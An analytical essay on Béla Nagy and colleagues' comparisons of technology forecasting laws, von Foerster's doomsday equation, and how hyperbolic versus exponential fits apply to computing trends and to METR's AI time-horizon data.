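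The curve was much steeper than in the illustration above, with *λ* close to −1, so each doubling took about half as long as the last. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the implied doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Critics pointed out that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy lasts. One critic, the public health expert Harold Dorn, expected the forecast to prove unreliable in record time.

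The formula did well for three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern told *Newsweek* that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993 (Gibbs, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026). The population growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, and birth rates then fell as people chose to have fewer children. The formula implied more than 25 billion people by 2020, but on November 13, 2026, there were around 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026). The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly (Space Daily, *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying*, 2026).

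Nagy and colleagues already knew in 2011 that the hyperbolic trend was breaking down, and they used it as an example of a regime change. It supports their main point, since the hyperbola described a long stretch of history well and then failed before reaching its asymptote. But the failure became visible more than 30 years before the asymptote's date, and the change behind it began even earlier. A singularity date is at best the latest time by which a trend must end. The change was also a gradual slowdown that demographers could follow and project, so it did not prevent prediction.

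They summarised von Foerster's paper as a prediction that people would literally be crushed to death, but he probably meant it less literally. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes von Foerster as a trained magician who never quite explained whether the paper was a warning, a satire or a trick. The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha, who discussed it with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the forecast was tongue-in-cheek. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show that extrapolation fails for systems that regulate themselves, and to urge people to limit population growth before scarce resources did it for them. That is closer to Nagy's own view of hyperbolas than the summary in the abstract.

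### Short spans and long ones

The 2011 paper rejects exponential progress in information technology, while the 2013 paper finds that exponentials forecast it quite well. This apparent disagreement comes mostly from the length of the series. If *λ* is −0.1, a doubling time of ten years shrinks to only 9.3 years over a decade, which is hard to notice in noisy data, but to about three years over a century.

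At the end of the 2013 paper, Nagy and colleagues called Moore's law a reasonable approximation only over short time spans. They suggested that it might do significantly worse than Wright's law over longer ones, as it would if production growth also sped up. They had not tested this. The 2011 results cover only information technology, so it is still unknown whether beer or aluminium production also improved faster than exponentially over a century.

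The 2011 paper also included no hindcasts and warned that the fitted curves may not predict the future. Koh and Magee published their data in 2006, so the years since then provide a rough test.

### Computing since the data ended

Under both the hyperbola and the double exponential, doubling times should have kept shrinking. The early evidence was mixed. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended Koh and Magee's series on computations per dollar with newer processors and found that it was still growing exponentially. But growth in memory per dollar had slowed, and processor clock speeds had stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Hard-drive prices rose after floods in Thailand damaged factories in October 2011 and were comparatively flat for some time afterwards.

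Improvement in ordinary computers later slowed further. Rik Blok recorded prices in Canadian shops and estimated doubling times from the trend in performance per dollar, giving most weight to the latest 18 months. In January 2021, when his data ended, memory per dollar was doubling every 53 months and internet bandwidth per dollar every 56. Processing performance per dollar was flat and disk capacity per dollar was falling. Blok described the slowdown as dramatic in a note added in 2025 to *Trends in Computing* (2011). His estimates are noisy, with a margin of 19 months either way for memory, and they leave out the specialised processors in data centres.

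Other measures have grown exponentially at a steady rate. *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends* (2026) plots computing speed, transistors per processor and memory per dollar, and all three follow straight lines on a logarithmic scale over several orders of magnitude. The line for speed, extended backwards, also passes through the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer and the IBM 608, an early transistor calculator. If growth had been superexponential, these older machines should lie above the line. Two machines are slight evidence, but they fit the hyperbola less well than the two-piece exponential, in which progress was slow in the mechanical era and then faster, at a constant rate, once computers became electronic.

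Nagy and colleagues had expected the historical trends to reach limits, and mentioned that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. The slowdown in consumer hardware bears out that expectation. It does not support a hyperbolic trend, because an exponential trend would have reached the same limits.

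## How the work reached futurists and AI forecasters

Nagy presented his comparison of forecasting formulas to futurists at the Singularity Summit in New York, held on 3 and 4 October 2009, more than three years before the 2013 paper appeared. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), organized the summit, and more than 800 people attended. Before the event, the Kurzweil Library quoted the institute's president, Michael Vassar, naming forecasting methods among the summit's new themes.

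Nagy's talk was titled "More than Moore: Comparing Forecasts of Technological Progress", according to the programme on Andy Ross's page *Singularity Summit 2009*. The title fits the results that Farmer had presented in June, but the programme has no summary of the talk. The timetable in *Conference sessions* (2009) lists Nagy for 20 minutes at 8 a.m. on Sunday. Kurzweil had closed Saturday with a talk on how predictable the exponential growth of information technology is. At least two people who wrote about the conference missed Nagy's talk. Razib Khan wrote in his own *Singularity Summit 2009* that he had wanted to see it but had slept for only four hours. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) skipped the first few talks of the day, considering them peripheral to the singularity.

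### Sandberg on saturated markets

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had also spoken at the summit. In July 2011 he was trying to model how brain scanning and computational neuroscience might develop, and he turned to Nagy's work for evidence on technological progress in general. *Progress curves* (Sandberg, 2011), his message to a futurist mailing list, linked to Nagy's slides and to a working paper by the team behind the 2013 study. A day later, The Kurzweil Library published nearly the same text, without a byline, as *Thinking quantitatively about technological progress* (2011).

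Sandberg described Sahal's relation correctly and pointed out that if cost depends on cumulative production, progress should stall when sales of a new product level off, which usually happens once most potential buyers have one. The stall would come from a lack of economic incentive, not a limit of physics or engineering.

This is broadly right but a little too strong. Under Wright's law, cost depends on the total number of units ever made, which keeps growing as long as people replace old units. Suppose an industry has made 10 million units, sells a steady million a year from then on, and cuts its costs by 20 per cent each time its total output doubles. A $100 product will cost $80 after ten years and $64 after thirty. Progress slows greatly, but it would stop only if sales did, which is more plausible for railways than for graphics cards (Sandberg mentioned both).

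Sandberg also suspected that some fields advance in jumps. A better algorithm for simulating fluids, for example, can be worth about a decade of Moore's law. He thought AI might advance this way too, if anyone found a good measure of its performance.

### Two misreadings about acceleration

In November 2011 a blogger welcomed Nagy's other paper as proof that Kurzweil had been right, in a post titled *Going Beyond Moore's Law*. This was partly correct. Kurzweil had proposed that information technology was improving faster than exponentially, and Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential. But they could not establish which faster curve was correct, and their results did not favour Kurzweil's. The blogger did distinguish a mathematical singularity in a fitted curve from a technological singularity.

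When the 2013 paper came out, MIT News made a smaller mistake on the same subject, describing the generalised Moore's law as the principle that "rates of improvement will increase exponentially over time". That is Kurzweil's double exponential, whereas under Moore's law the percentage rate of improvement is constant.

Press coverage also differed on how much the choice of formula matters. Trancik told MIT News that some of the proposals did "markedly better than others", while Philip Ball reported in *Nature* that the laws hardly differed. Ball described the size of the effect more accurately, since the choice of formula mattered far less than the technology. His article, which Scientific American reprinted as *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*, names Trancik and Farmer but not Nagy.

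Ball also asked William Nordhaus, whose own formula had dropped out of the comparison, for an outside view. Nordhaus warned that technologies that fail in the market never enter the data, so the laws cannot show which of many young energy technologies will survive. Farmer was more hopeful and told Ball that "we have more control over these things than we might think". That is true only if production causes costs to fall, which the 62 series could not establish. The later study of wartime production partly supports Farmer's view.

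### MIRI and LessWrong

MIRI returned to Nagy's work in 2014, when Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, and Lila Rieber published their survey of trends in information technology. Muehlhauser kept meeting readers of Kurzweil and similar authors who believed that every information technology always improves exponentially. He and Rieber cited the 2013 paper for the more modest claim that exponential trends are surprisingly common. They added that such trends should make people less quick to dismiss a future because it sounds absurd.

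They then used the Performance Curve Database and other sources to chart two exceptions, computer memory and disk storage. For memory, they also quoted a textbook's statement that chip capacity had quadrupled every three years for two decades but doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. They used Nagy's work carefully, but did not warn that the database is not a representative sample.

The project also appears in the wiki entry on technological forecasting at LessWrong, an online forum with many readers interested in AI risk. Contributors called "Bela Nagy's performance curve database" perhaps the most systematic attempt to extrapolate from past data. They wrote this in an early version of the entry, when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute. They gave Nagy too much credit for a collection that belonged to the Santa Fe Institute, and they confused the data with the forecasts that he and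 his colleagues made from them. The rest of the entry is sound. Contributors cautioned that nobody can tell an exponential from the early part of an S-curve, and in a later edit added that every real exponential eventually fails.

### Is AI progress exponential or faster?

Forecasters now ask the same question about AI that Nagy and colleagues asked about information technology in 2011. The forecasters' main evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and has developed something like the measure Sandberg wanted. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times to measure the tasks' difficulty. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

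In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR estimated the best horizon at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

The AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast from April 2025, assumed that doubling times would keep shrinking. In its superexponential case, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. This is the hyperbola that Nagy fitted in 2011, with *λ* at about −0.15 (2^−0.15 is 0.9). Anyone who assumes a fixed percentage cut per doubling will arrive at the same curve, so the match is not a sign of Nagy's influence.

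The assumption makes a very large difference after about a year. The table starts from METR's latest figures, a horizon of 27 hours that next doubles in 3.6 months.

| Assumption | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours | 28,000 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 390 hours | 37,000 hours | infinite |

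The main weakness of the second row is that the deadline follows almost entirely from the assumption. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, all future doublings together take 36 months, ten times as long as the next one. The date depends only on the next doubling time and the size of the cut, so a horizon of 27 minutes would become infinite on the same date as one of 27 hours. Nobody can measure the cut well from a few years of data.

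The infinity is less of a problem here than it was for Nagy. No disk can store infinitely many bits, but an AI that could finish any task a person could, however long, would by definition have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible, the curve has to bend upwards eventually, though it need not do so soon or follow a hyperbola.

The measurements do not yet show whether the doubling time is still shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's estimates from January 2026, which give a doubling every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days since 2023. The latest figure is about 110 days. A steadily shrinking doubling time would fit these figures, but a single change of pace in 2023 or 2024 would fit about as well, because an average that starts in 2019 includes the slow years. The latest estimate also falls just inside the 95 per cent interval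 for the trend since 2023, which was 107 to 161 days, so there may have been no further speed-up. Nagy and colleagues had the same trouble distinguishing a hyperbola from two joined exponentials, even with a century of data.

Some of the apparent acceleration also came from changes in the test. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper.

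The slope seems robust to uncertainty about how long people need for each task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplied every task's time by the same factor would not affect the doubling time, but an error mainly in the long tasks would, and it could create or hide a bend in the curve. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

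### Reasons for a bend, and for a plateau

Growth could plausibly speed up because AI can help develop better AI. In one scenario in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. It accelerates as AI takes over more of the work, settles into a faster exponential once AI does all of it, and finally saturates. A hyperbola could then fit the period of acceleration well and still give poor predictions of what follows.

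That middle stretch may have begun. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic, whose models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. This is better evidence of acceleration than a bend in the chart because it includes a probable cause, but one doubling of the pace does not show that the pace will keep rising.

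*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and finds a plateau and continued exponential growth both plausible and about equally well supported. An early plateau now looks unlikely. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), and the best public models have since reached more than five times that, though on a different set of tasks.

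S-curves have misled forecasters of technology before. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe a long dispute between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, who argued that many of Kurzweil's exponentials were really the middle of S-curves. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected adoption to level off at around 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent. Early on, the ceiling of an S-curve is as hard to estimate as the singularity date of a hyperbola.

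A more serious doubt is whether the tasks represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios for the original AI 2027 scenario were 111 and 114. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, but Naam found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. Four months is a short period, but evidence of this kind could settle the question.

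METR has begun to include tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks with answers that a computer can check are easier to measure and to train on, so a trend based on them probably overstates progress on other tasks. This is a different form of Nordhaus's point about survivors.

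Moore's and Wright's laws can contribute little to this debate. They describe the cost of a unit that keeps doing the same job, whereas a time horizon measures how difficult a job the best model can do, regardless of cost. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adopts an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 per cent of the growth in horizons and more computing power for the rest. Companies can get more computing power by spending more, even if its price does not fall. Forecasters might use a cost law to predict the price of a computation, or of running a model of fixed ability, but they cannot use it to predict how much computation a year-long research project would take, or whether any amount would be enough.
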